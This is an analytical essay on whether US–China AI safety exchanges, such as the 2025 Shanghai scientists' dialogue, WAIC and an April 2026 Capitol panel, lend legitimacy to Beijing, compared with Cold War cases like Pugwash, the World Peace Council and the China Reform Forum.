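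A text about CnAISDA's session at WAIC, published on the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025), is vaguer but perhaps more useful to the state. It first lists the four Turing Award winners who attended, including Hinton and Bengio. It later reports that international peers at the conference highly praised Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, but it names none of these peers. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of how they carry out these commitments "relatively generic".

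The city also publicised the opposite view. Seven weeks after Hinton's visit, Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, told a different conference in Shanghai that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that people who benefit from the fear stoke it. The same city website reported his remarks under the headline *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025). Shanghai probably wanted eminent scientists to visit and cared less about what they said, since a government trying to use their authority to support a position on AI safety would not publicise both men.

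The main reason to suspect that the statement advanced a state aim is that the scientists asked for an international body and Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO the day after their dialogue ended. But the scientists wanted a body that would help verify that AI systems stay within red lines, while official media said in 2025 that WAICO's aims were cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. A hurried reader of TechNode (2025), a technology news site, could conclude that Hinton and Schmidt had endorsed WAICO, because it reported the proposal and said in the same paragraph that they had "echoed" calls for international cooperation. The scientists' three demands also do not concern chip exports, development aid or open-source software, which Beijing cares about more.

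The text of the statement therefore did little for Beijing's programme, but the dialogue itself may have done more. Concordia AI believes this was Hinton's first visit to China. He also spoke at WAIC and met Chen and a vice-minister of science and technology. The dialogue may well have helped to bring him. If so, it contributed to the "stellar cast" even though the national newspapers ignored its conclusions.

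### The Chinese public

The city described Hinton's meeting with Chen on its official WeChat account, which people in China read, so the first two premises hold for this audience. The third is unproven because none of the experiments in this section tested an AI exchange, and the evidence on what audiences believe comes from studies of other kinds of publicity.

The closest study of Chinese audiences is *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022). Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real nationalist propaganda videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state newscasts. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted for up to a week. But the videos did not change viewers' opinions of the government's performance.

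The findings apply only loosely here, because a video meant to arouse anger at foreigners is almost the opposite of a news item about a foreigner praising Shanghai. But they are evidence against assuming that a successful state media broadcast must also raise the government's standing. The fourth premise looks weak for this audience too, because a government that controls the news can promote Chinese AI without help from Canada. A foreign laureate might be more believable than an official on whether the outside world respects China, but nobody has measured this.

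### Other countries

Evidence of persuasion is much stronger outside China. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in 19 countries on six continents that tested real videos from the Chinese and American governments' foreign broadcasters. According to the online magazine Domino Theory, respondents in four groups answered the same questions on a six-point scale before and after watching videos. One group watched four videos from China Global Television Network (CGTN), the Chinese state broadcaster. Another watched four from American government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America, a third watched two from each side, and a control group watched nature videos.

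The Diplomat (2024) reports that 54 per cent of respondents who watched the Chinese videos preferred the Chinese political model to the American one, compared with 16 per cent of the control group. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, which summarises an earlier draft of the paper, reports that American videos were less effective, raising support for the American system by 8 percentage points. It also reports that preference for China's system still rose when respondents saw both sides' videos, but only by 6 points.

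The jump from 16 to 54 per cent reflects a small change in the average respondent, who, according to the study, moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. The six-point scale has no midpoint, so when many people near the middle move slightly from one side to the other, the percentages change greatly. The experiment also required respondents to watch four CGTN videos in a row. Most people never choose to do that, and those who see one video will probably see other news as well. The 6-point result, from people who saw both sides, is therefore a better guide to ordinary life. Even that may be too high, since CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted that opinions of China had been declining overall despite Beijing's spending on state media, scholarships and Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language centres at foreign universities.

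The content of the videos is a bigger limitation in applying the experiment to AI exchanges. The videos persuaded people by presenting the Chinese government as competent and good at producing growth and stability. The experiment compared one government's videos with the other's, not a video featuring a respected foreigner with the same video without him, so it leaves open whether Hinton's appearance makes a CGTN report about Chinese AI more persuasive.

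Research on election observers comes closer to this question, because observers are outsiders whose presence can make a government's conduct look acceptable. In *Who's There?* (2018), Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather used a large, nationally representative survey experiment in Tunisia and found that observers could make an election more credible to local people, but only if those people thought the observers were unbiased and able to detect fraud. The Arab League's observers raised credibility the most because Tunisians thought them relatively capable and unbiased, although international critics consider their work poor.

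Bush and Prather's finding partly supports the critics' argument. It means that foreign approval can confer legitimacy, and that the audience's opinion of the foreigner matters more than the quality of his inspection. An audience in Nairobi might well think Hinton capable and unbiased. But unlike election observers, whose job is to judge the election, Hinton gave no verdict on China's AI policy. The analogy with observers fits Dzodin's article, which invents such a verdict, better than it fits Hinton's visit.

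*Rising Powers and Grassroots Image Management* (Samuel Brazys and Alexander Dukalskis, 2019) found that press coverage was more favourable in tone towards China near active Confucius Institutes. The study was observational, so it cannot fully rule out that the institutes opened where opinion was already improving. The finding also may not apply to a scientist's week-long visit, because a Confucius Institute operates in one place for years.

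The fourth premise matters most for this audience because Beijing wants developing countries to accept it as a leader on AI. In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *The impact of China's rising soft power*, Mattingly wrote that Beijing's messages were "particularly resonant in developing countries" such as Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Ten of the countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement were African, according to the German broadcaster DW.

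But governments have more obvious reasons to sign the WAICO agreement than a scientist's reputation. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that Xi promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings, as well as training places. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, the organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and others. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If governments mainly want capacity-building, a famous scientist's worries about loss of control are unlikely to decide whether they join a Chinese organisation. Joining does not imply loyalty to China either. Kazakhstan signed the agreement within weeks of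 joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI.

A scientist's visit is also only a small part of the publicity available to Beijing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the 2026 WAIC, as did the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. A finance minister seeking reassurance that WAICO is respectable will probably care more about Guterres's presence than about Hinton's visit the year before.

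The authorities still seek endorsements from foreign experts and sometimes overstate them. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), a compilation posted by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says in its introduction that WAICO won "widespread praise from international guests". The quotations are more varied. Joseph Wafula, who directs an AI centre in Kenya, was "very happy" about the announcement. Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme hoped for an invitation to take part and said more cooperation was needed. Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's technology assessment office, saw a "huge opportunity" for a more cooperative approach but did not mention WAICO. The introduction presents general goodwill as approval of WAICO, and readers may easily make the same mistake.

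### Western publics and officials

Western officials are more likely than a television audience to know who took part in a dialogue and what the statement said. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment urged Britain's foreign secretary to discuss AI safety in Beijing. He cited consensus statements by leading scientists from both sides as evidence of a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western thinking, and recommended that Britain take up three of their proposals. This is legitimation in the literal sense, because joint statements made Chinese counterparts look more acceptable to a Western reader. Whether it did harm depends on whether the convergence is real. Singer kept his recommendation narrow, saying that China's rules on AI-generated content undermine freedom of expression and that Britain should check technical exchanges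 in case they improve Chinese AI.

Chinese experts make similar use of the exchanges. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an English essay that Tsinghua posted during Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao (2026) argues that China has repeatedly shown its openness to dialogue. Part of her evidence is that Chinese scientists and policy experts have "actively participated" in international discussions of AI safety. She then asks Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a rival. Participation shows that Chinese experts are allowed to travel and talk, but it is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit on its own companies.

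Some Western groups find Beijing's statements encouraging even without a joint event. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, compiled official Chinese remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI's proposal would fail without China, so it has its own reason to look for signs that Beijing is a plausible partner.

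It is hard to find a policy that any of this changed. Washington agreed to new talks in May 2026, but Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern had risen in both countries after Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. That concern explains the timing better than a statement by scientists from the previous summer. Appearing with Chinese experts can also create suspicion instead of approval, and a panel with two of them at the US Capitol in April 2026 ended in a public dispute.

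China can also give standing to others. Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, despite domestic objections, and China signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States and the EU. Singer notes that Chinese leaders have since repeatedly praised the summit. Their praise helped Britain's claim to lead on AI safety, much as Hinton's presence helped Shanghai.

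### Reasons to engage anyway

Defenders of the exchanges rarely deny that Beijing publicises them, but argue that the benefits outweigh this. Several of them take part in the exchanges, so they know more about them but also have a reason to judge them generously. Concordia AI, for example, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, had signed the Shanghai statement, interpreted it as evidence of a growing consensus. Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, co-wrote a guide for organisers of such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). The guide appeared on the day of the first dialogue and described such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks.

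The hawkish defence of talks is that they yield information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She added that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument was about government talks, and a scientist would find it awkward to repeat because it could make every Chinese colleague look like an intelligence source.

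This benefit can outweigh the drawback only if participants learn something that China does not publish and pass it to someone who can use it. Much can already be learned without a visit. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests of 18 advanced models are public, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted, as AI Frontiers reported, that the work was converging with British and American risk evaluations. In private conversation, participants might learn which officials had read the results, or whether a company had changed anything because of them.

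This favours closed meetings over public ones. During the same WAIC, Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. It followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Such a meeting attracts little press coverage, whereas a keynote speaker at a state conference is widely photographed and learns little. However, outsiders have to trust the participants about how much they learned. Brookings (2026) says its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua explored issues before the two governments had fixed their positions, but Brookings is assessing a programme it organises.

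Another defence of engagement is that if careful scientists stay away, others will take their place. Sutton's speech supports this, because less than two months after hosting Hinton, who fears AI, Shanghai found a Turing Award winner who considers such fear exaggerated. The defence works if the careful scientist would tell people something that the replacement would not, and if people would hear it. Hinton's visit partly meets these conditions, because readers of Xinhua and China Daily learned that he thinks AI could escape human control, but not what he wanted developers to do.

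The critics' argument is also weaker if scientists are replaceable, because one scientist's refusal then deprives Beijing of very little. Only a refusal by most of the famous candidates would make a difference, and even that might not be noticeable now that heads of government and the UN Secretary-General attend.

The most ambitious defence of engagement is that foreign attention strengthens the Chinese experts who worry about catastrophe, and there are some encouraging signs. The 2025 WAIC was the first to give a main session to AI safety, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the same conference that self-improving AI could exceed human control. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) concluded that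 China had begun to invest more in safety and that concern about the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided".

Other signs are less encouraging. Concordia AI counted 16 WAIC forums on safety and governance in 2025, compared with 15 the year before, and found few new positions in the official summary of Li Qiang's opening speech. Before the conference, Singer and colleagues had called it an early test of how seriously China's leaders would take the most advanced AI and whether concrete commitments would follow, in their study of CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The results were mixed. The companies' revised commitments mentioned risks in "frontier fields" but did not define them.

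The benefits of the exchanges can outweigh the harm only if the exchanges helped cause the experts' influence. Chinese models improved greatly over the same period, and that alone could have frightened people. The spread of particular ideas is a better clue. At the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their creators. Four months later, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory suggested red lines and "yellow" warning lines at WAIC, and the framework that his laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 has red lines covering self-replication and deception. The idea may have come from the dialogue, but the framework also resembles the safety policies of Western AI companies, which were available online. It would help settle the matter if Zhou or his colleagues said where they got the idea, or if a Chinese official described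 a decision that a foreign scientist had changed.

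## Past cases of states using expert exchanges for influence

Any written instructions given to Chinese delegates to the AI dialogues, or reports they file afterwards, are secret, but historians have read the equivalent documents for some Cold War meetings.

The World Peace Council and the Pugwash conferences of scientists both brought people from different countries together over the danger of nuclear war. The Council was a Soviet front, an organisation that presented itself as independent while serving Moscow. Western governments suspected that the Pugwash conferences were one too.

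### The World Peace Council

In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection by historians who worked in archives on both sides of the Cold War, Geoffrey Roberts traces the World Peace Council to a congress of intellectuals in Wrocław, Poland, in August 1948. French and Polish communists had the idea, and Moscow then gave the new movement money and political support. The Council was founded in November 1950, and its president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, Nobel laureate and Communist.

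Before every meeting of the movement's leaders, the Soviet party told its two main representatives, the writers Ilya Ehrenburg and Aleksandr Fadeev, what line to take. Roberts found that these instructions often repeated what the two men had recommended after talking to Joliot-Curie and his colleagues, so he rejects the view that the Council merely passed on Soviet policy. *The World Peace Council and Soviet Active Measures* is closer to that view, and holds that the Cominform, Moscow's bureau for coordinating communist parties, set the peace front's direction at a meeting in November 1949. The movement generally kept to the line, whoever drafted it. When Stalin fell out with Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, it broke off relations with the Yugoslav peace committee, though a campaign concerned only with nuclear war had no obvious reason to do so.

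More than half a billion people signed the movement's Stockholm Appeal of 1950, which called for a ban on nuclear weapons. Many of them lived in the Soviet Union or China, where refusing may have been risky, but 17 million were in Italy and 15 million in France.

Rob Prince, an American, worked at the World Peace Council's secretariat in Helsinki from 1986 to 1990. In *Robert Prince, 1992, on the World Peace Council*, he says that it became an "official Soviet tool" after the Italians and French, who thought it too close to Soviet policy, left in the early 1960s. In *The Ghost Ship of Lönnrotinkatu* (1992), he reports that the Soviet Peace Committee funded and tightly controlled the Council, and that a congress in 1990 voted down an external audit. According to the Heritage Foundation's *At the U.N., Soviet Fronts Pose As Nongovernmental Organizations*, a US House subcommittee put Soviet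 subsidies to the Council at $50 million in 1979 alone. Heritage is a conservative think tank and not a neutral source, but Prince, who was on the left, also writes of "untold millions".

Much of the money bought very little influence. *Following the Money Trail at the World Peace Council* (Prince, 1992) explains that the Council gave free tickets and hotel rooms to foreigners who were mostly just curious. It then showed the lists of participants to officials in Moscow, who had never seen a real peace movement and judged the Council by these lists. Prince is an angry witness, but the Council's own minutes support his account of the money. In 1992 the Council's president wrote that he did not know who or what had created the fund that kept it running.

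Some Americans greatly overestimated the Council's power. *Reagan Faults Disarmament Drive* reports President Reagan's claim that disarmament demonstrations were "all sponsored" by the Council, which the Soviet Union had "paid for". An official of a Quaker organisation said that Reagan was "all wet". American peace groups disputed the word "all" but not his description of the Council.

### What Western governments suspected of Pugwash

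In July 1957, 22 scientists, including a Soviet group, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They were responding to a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others called for such a conference. Meetings followed once or twice a year.

The suspicions had some basis. According to Roberts, the call for a conference entered the manifesto at the insistence of Joliot-Curie, then head of the World Peace Council, although Joseph Rotblat, the first secretary-general of Pugwash, credited Russell in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*. The physicist Eric Burhop, who helped organise the first meeting, was active in the pro-Soviet peace movement. CNN (2019) describes newly discovered files showing that British officers tapped his phone, opened his letters and watched him, and that they increasingly suspected he had spied for the Soviet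 Union. Cyrus Eaton, the American industrialist who paid for the first conference, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from Moscow in 1960.

British officials at first dismissed the Pugwash conferences as "communist front gatherings". In the United States, Senator Thomas Dodd issued a report in 1961 that called them "communist conclaves" and treated the American scientists as dupes. Paul Rubinson, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse's collection, notes that Dodd relied on favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. Those articles were good evidence that communists liked Pugwash but little evidence of who controlled it. Other critics accused the American group of being a CIA puppet, and Rubinson found that its members spent much more time discussing that charge than the charge of communist influence.

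### What the archives showed

Dodd was closer to right about the Soviet delegation than he could have shown from his newspaper cuttings. Fabian Lüscher used the papers of the Soviet Pugwash committee for his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, and found that the Party leadership approved the members of the first delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

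Later delegations carried written directives. The directives for the 1958 conference at Lac Beauport, Quebec, ran to twelve pages. Delegates were to mobilise scientists against nuclear tests, bring up the recently launched Soviet satellites, and maintain that civilian nuclear installations were harmless. At the next conference, in Austria, the delegation was supposed to get participants to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. In their reports afterwards, the delegates assured Moscow that they had followed their instructions.

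The Soviet Communist Party also used the Pugwash conferences at home. In 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the Party should exploit the growing movement of worried scientists to support its demands for disarmament. Within weeks Soviet newspapers were praising Pugwash, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing the government's latest proposal on nuclear tests, and more than 2,000 scientists and scholars had gathered in Moscow to call for a ban.

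All this fits the definition of influence work, but the same files also show Western ideas reaching the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a small group of Americans and Soviets hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet delegation and had belonged to the Party since 1932, took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with the support of the scientific head of the atomic programme. The leadership approved, but the talks did not take place until after the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. They grew into a standing Soviet-American study group. Topchiev also sent the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard defended a nuclear "balance of terror", which contradicted Soviet policy. He advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union, but the leadership had a chance to read it.

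Historians disagree about how highly Moscow valued Pugwash. Doubravka Olšáková, working from Czech archives, argues that Pugwash was the Soviets' preferred channel for their peace proposals. Matthew Evangelista found that the Soviet foreign ministry much preferred openly communist-friendly organisations until Khrushchev overruled it.

Western governments tried to use the conferences too. Before the Moscow meeting, the British government asked a senior nuclear official, John Cockcroft, to assemble a team that was scientifically strong and politically reliable. In 1962 it tried to influence what the British delegates would say, and in 1963 the Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at that year's conference.

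Officials also found it hard to tell Soviet manipulation from sincere disagreement. After the 1964 Pugwash conference in Czechoslovakia, where a working group opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, Llewellyn Thompson of the US State Department complained of a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". The physicist Bernard Feld, who chaired the American group, thought access to influential scientists in Eastern Europe was worth an occasional Soviet propaganda gain. But Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, connects the sharper criticism of the Western alliance in Pugwash statements with a "European turn" in the organisation. Many Western Europeans had their own reasons to dislike NATO's nuclear plans.

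Pugwash and the World Peace Council both had participants under Soviet instructions, but they differed in their Western participants. The Council depended on Soviet money and eventually had few independent members left to object to anything. At Pugwash, Soviet delegates complained to Moscow that the Americans had started arguments throughout the 1960 conference. That year Eaton, who had paid Pugwash's bills, told a news agency that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because Washington would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse found that the strongest reaction came from the three American members of Pugwash's governing committee, who distanced themselves from Eaton.

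### What Pugwash contributed to arms control

Jerome Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, attended the Moscow conference and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. Conservative senators later said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner while their government was planning the tests. But in August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests.

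Wiesner had thus brought home a message that suited Soviet policy, from delegates who worked under Party instructions. The message was misleading about the near future but broadly correct about what Moscow would eventually sign. In 1987 he wrote that his Pugwash contacts had been "very important" to his efforts. Ignoring everything the Soviet scientists said because the Party had briefed them would have been a larger mistake than being misled about the near future.

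Pugwash's contribution to the treaty is harder to judge. The two governments had other unofficial channels, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both. Rubinson has argued that scientists on both sides helped make a complete test ban impossible because they accepted the logic of nuclear deterrence. Bernd Kubbig, who studied the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers", a term that credits them with the first contacts rather than the agreement itself.

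British Pugwash (2025) makes larger claims in a booklet about its own history. It says that links between American and Soviet members gave the two governments an unofficial channel during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a study group on conventional forces helped create the conditions for arms treaties in 1987 and 1990. Evangelista, who has studied these questions for decades and is sympathetic to the scientists, is more careful. In the closing chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, he writes that many of the other chapters are "curiously devoid" of discussion of Pugwash's impact on war and peace. The Nobel committee gave Pugwash and Rotblat the Peace Prize in 1995.

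The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first Pugwash conference, but Beijing stopped its scientists from taking part after 1960 and did not let them return until 1985. A government that decides who may attend can close such a channel whenever it likes, though this one did not close completely because Zhou kept in touch with his foreign colleagues in the meantime.

### The China Reform Forum

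The best-known Chinese case is more recent, and less of the evidence for it is public. In *Spies and Lies* (2022), Joske argues that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) spent decades shaping what influential foreigners believed about China. He draws on interviews with defectors and intelligence officers, classified Chinese documents, and many obscure but public Chinese sources.

In an interview for The Diplomat's *'Spies and Lies'* (2023), Joske said that numerous Ministry of State Security officers had worked under cover as leaders and scholars at the China Reform Forum, a think tank in Beijing. In the early 2000s, the Forum seemed unusually well connected, and foreign scholars, diplomats and business figures sought it out. The US embassy treated many of the officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables.

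The Forum's message was that China would rise peacefully and would inevitably become more liberal. In November 2003 Zheng Bijian, a Party official associated with the Forum, gave a widely circulated speech on China's "peaceful rise". The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China's Peaceful Rise* quotes Joske's description of the Forum as "an MSS-controlled front group that had selected him [Zheng] as its latest figurehead". Part of the evidence is the address under which the Forum registered with the government. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, praised Zheng's account as a "quasi-official policy statement". If Joske is right, it was quasi-official, since the MSS is part of the government, but Kissinger still needed to know whether the government meant it.

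Joske describes other, similar operations. A Hamiltonian Journal review of the book lists the financier George Soros, the former Australian prime minister Bob Hawke and employees of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, among the "unwitting but enthusiastic participants". In the 1980s, Soros set up a fund to support civil society in China. The fund had to work with a Chinese partner body, which, according to Joske, was a front under a senior MSS officer. That body used the exchange for influence work and used its association with Soros to gain legitimacy in China and abroad.

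In *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, Julian Ku (2023), a law professor at Hofstra University, says that Joske is "on solid ground" in showing how deeply the MSS penetrated contacts between American and Chinese elites. Ku also agrees that Washington kept up its policy of engagement for too long, but he doubts that the MSS was the reason. The United States was fighting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and American officials wanted to believe that China would cause no trouble. China's behaviour at the time gave them some reason to believe it. For example, China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea and had not yet begun regular intrusions into the waters around islands that it disputes with Japan. Ku thinks that Washington would probably have reached the same conclusion without any help from the MSS.

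His argument weakens Joske's claim about results more than the one about methods, but it does not rule out an effect. People are easier to persuade of what they already want to believe, and a well-connected Chinese scholar could have given an American official a respectable reason to stop looking for contrary evidence. The embassy cables could help to settle this. They prove that the message reached American officials, but diplomats often quote people they distrust. A historian could check whether officials who relied on the Forum judged China differently from colleagues who did not, and whether they later changed their minds. An internal MSS assessment of the operation would also help, although people who run such operations tend to exaggerate their success, as the World Peace Council's lists of participants suggest.

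Ku does not want Americans to stop meeting Chinese experts. He recommends that they apply an "MSS discount" to what most of them say.

### Recurring steps and their signs

The cases share a sequence of steps. Each step leaves signs that an outsider could look for, but most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

1. **A friendly host body.** The guest meets an organisation that looks more independent than it is. Warning signs include an address or staff in common with a government agency and accounts that nobody outside may examine. In China, official ties alone prove little.
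2. **Privileged access.** The host arranges meetings, or offers inside knowledge, that the guest could not get elsewhere. Access that a think tank's size and published work cannot explain deserves a question. The answer may be harmless: Topchiev could reach Khrushchev because he helped to run the Soviet Academy of Sciences.
3. **Selective candour.** The host speaks frankly about some subjects, which makes the guest more inclined to trust him on others. The sign is a sudden loss of frankness. In October 1956 Topchiev readily discussed the nuclear danger with Russell at a meeting in Wales, but when Russell asked about the uprising in Hungary, he replied that he could not judge it without Soviet newspapers. Another sign is several people offering the same "private" opinion in nearly the same words. Fear can produce both signs without any plan to influence the guest, because people who worry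 about punishment also avoid dangerous subjects.
4. **A message that the guest carries home.** The guest repeats the host's claim in a memo, an article or a briefing, where it gains the authority of an independent expert. An investigator can look for borrowed phrases such as "peaceful rise", and for a change of view that follows a visit and no other new evidence. But the guest may simply have heard something true.

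Pugwash went through all four steps and still helped two hostile governments talk, so the signs justify a closer look at an exchange but are not enough to classify it. The most practical check is to compare the message with what the state then does. Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 contradicted what Wiesner had heard, though the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty largely confirmed it. For an AI dialogue, the check would be whether a binding rule on testing follows a Chinese expert's assurances.

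The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* of Joske says that Chinese operations tend to work on influential individuals through intermediaries, whereas Russian ones aim at whole populations. If so, a closed workshop with a dozen policy advisers would be a more attractive target than a speech to thousands at WAIC. This complicates the case for engagement, which is strongest for closed meetings.

### Applying the cases to AI safety exchanges

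None of these works documents a state using an AI safety exchange in this way, because the Cold War studies concern nuclear weapons and *Spies and Lies* appeared a year before the International Dialogues on AI Safety began.

If nobody else has established such a case, that is only weak evidence that the exchanges are not used for influence, because proof emerges late. Historians could not read the Soviet directives of 1958 until after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Joske's book came out almost two decades after Zheng's speech. The foreign participants he describes did not know whom they were dealing with, so asking them at the time would have revealed nothing. Western intelligence may not have been much help either. According to The Brush Pass' *Alex Joske on China's Influence Operations Abroad*, American officials clearly understood how the KGB worked but had no comparable understanding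 of its Chinese counterparts.

A lack of known cases is to be expected whether an operation is well hidden or doesn't exist, so it is not evidence of a hidden one. A critic who treats it as suspicious has made his theory impossible to refute. How much weight it deserves depends on how hard anyone has looked. Dodd's staff read newspapers, and could have read them for years without learning about twelve pages of secret instructions. An inquiry that examined an AI dialogue's funding, interviewed its participants separately and traced what they later told their governments would be much more likely to find something, so if it found nothing, that would be real evidence in the dialogue's favour.

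## The dispute over the April 2026 Capitol panel with two Chinese experts

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion at the US Capitol about whether AI could threaten human survival. The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and two experts who joined by video from China, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The event lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

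Five weeks earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had unveiled a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules. The panel was about a different subject, but critics soon described it and the bill as parts of one Chinese influence campaign.

### What the two Chinese experts said

The newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, so readers can check most later claims about the event.

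Zeng said that nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. He, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a public statement, which he summarised as "we should stop superintelligence". His institute had sorted AI dangers into 94 classes, and he said that each had a counterpart in human behaviour because the models learn from human data. He added that perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible, citing Gödel and Turing. This argument is loose, because Turing proved that no single method can settle certain questions for every program, but that does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run, and thought a superintelligence might turn out "super altruistic". He wanted humans to keep control of nuclear weapons, scientists to stay independent, and governments to move from consensus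 to practical measures.

Xue called international efforts on AI risk "fragmented" and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the slowness of regulation compared with the technology, and geopolitics. When Sanders asked what China was doing, he described a step-by-step approach that began with general principles, followed by laws on data and cybersecurity and then specific rules as new products appeared. He admitted that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He asked people to stop describing AI as a race between the United States and China. He also asked the two countries to find "safe zones" for cooperating on safety standards and protocols, and to help poorer countries get access to AI.

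The first and last of these match Beijing's aims, while the request about safety standards is closer to what Western safety researchers want. Neither Chinese guest mentioned data centres or export controls, or asked the United States to slow down alone. The Western speakers made the strongest demands. Krueger said of the race to superintelligence, "We absolutely need to stop it", and Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as sandwich shops must.

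The discussion was less useful for learning about China. Xue said recent Chinese rules were meant to ensure that online information was accurate and true, but nobody asked him who decides what is true. Krueger said the most common reply he hears to calls for a slowdown is "what about China?" Two advisers to the Chinese government took part by video, but nobody asked them whether Beijing would accept a binding limit on its own developers.

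### The objections and Sanders's answer

Much of the criticism came before the guests spoke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, as Domino Theory reported. In another post, quoted by Pekingnology, he said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

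Fox News reported further objections. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and said that Sanders wanted to give the same government "a seat at the table". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, thought Sanders's concerns about AI were overstated. He considered them worth discussing, but not with the Chinese Communist Party.

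The critics were right that both guests had official roles, since Xue chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and Zeng is a member. Fox News quotes one of them, apparently Zeng, as telling TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking" through such committees. When Sanders introduced his guests, he disclosed the committee posts and Xue's fellowship at the Brookings Institution in Washington, but he did not mention that Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council. During the discussion, Zeng called for scientists to keep "a very independent role" and offered the four speakers as an example, which overstated his and Xue's independence given their official roles.

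Sanders responded on the day of the panel, telling reporters that if Trump could meet Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). During the panel, he said he was "surprised and delighted" to read that AI safety would apparently be on the agenda when the presidents met in May, and called this a good start.

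His comparison is imperfect, because a president negotiates for his country while a panel gives its guests an audience. It does count against the view that Americans should not discuss AI safety with China at all, but Bessent evidently does not hold that view, since he led the American side at the New York talks that September. He objected to the panel on the narrower ground that foreigners should not advise Americans on American laws, which is consistent with negotiating with Beijing.

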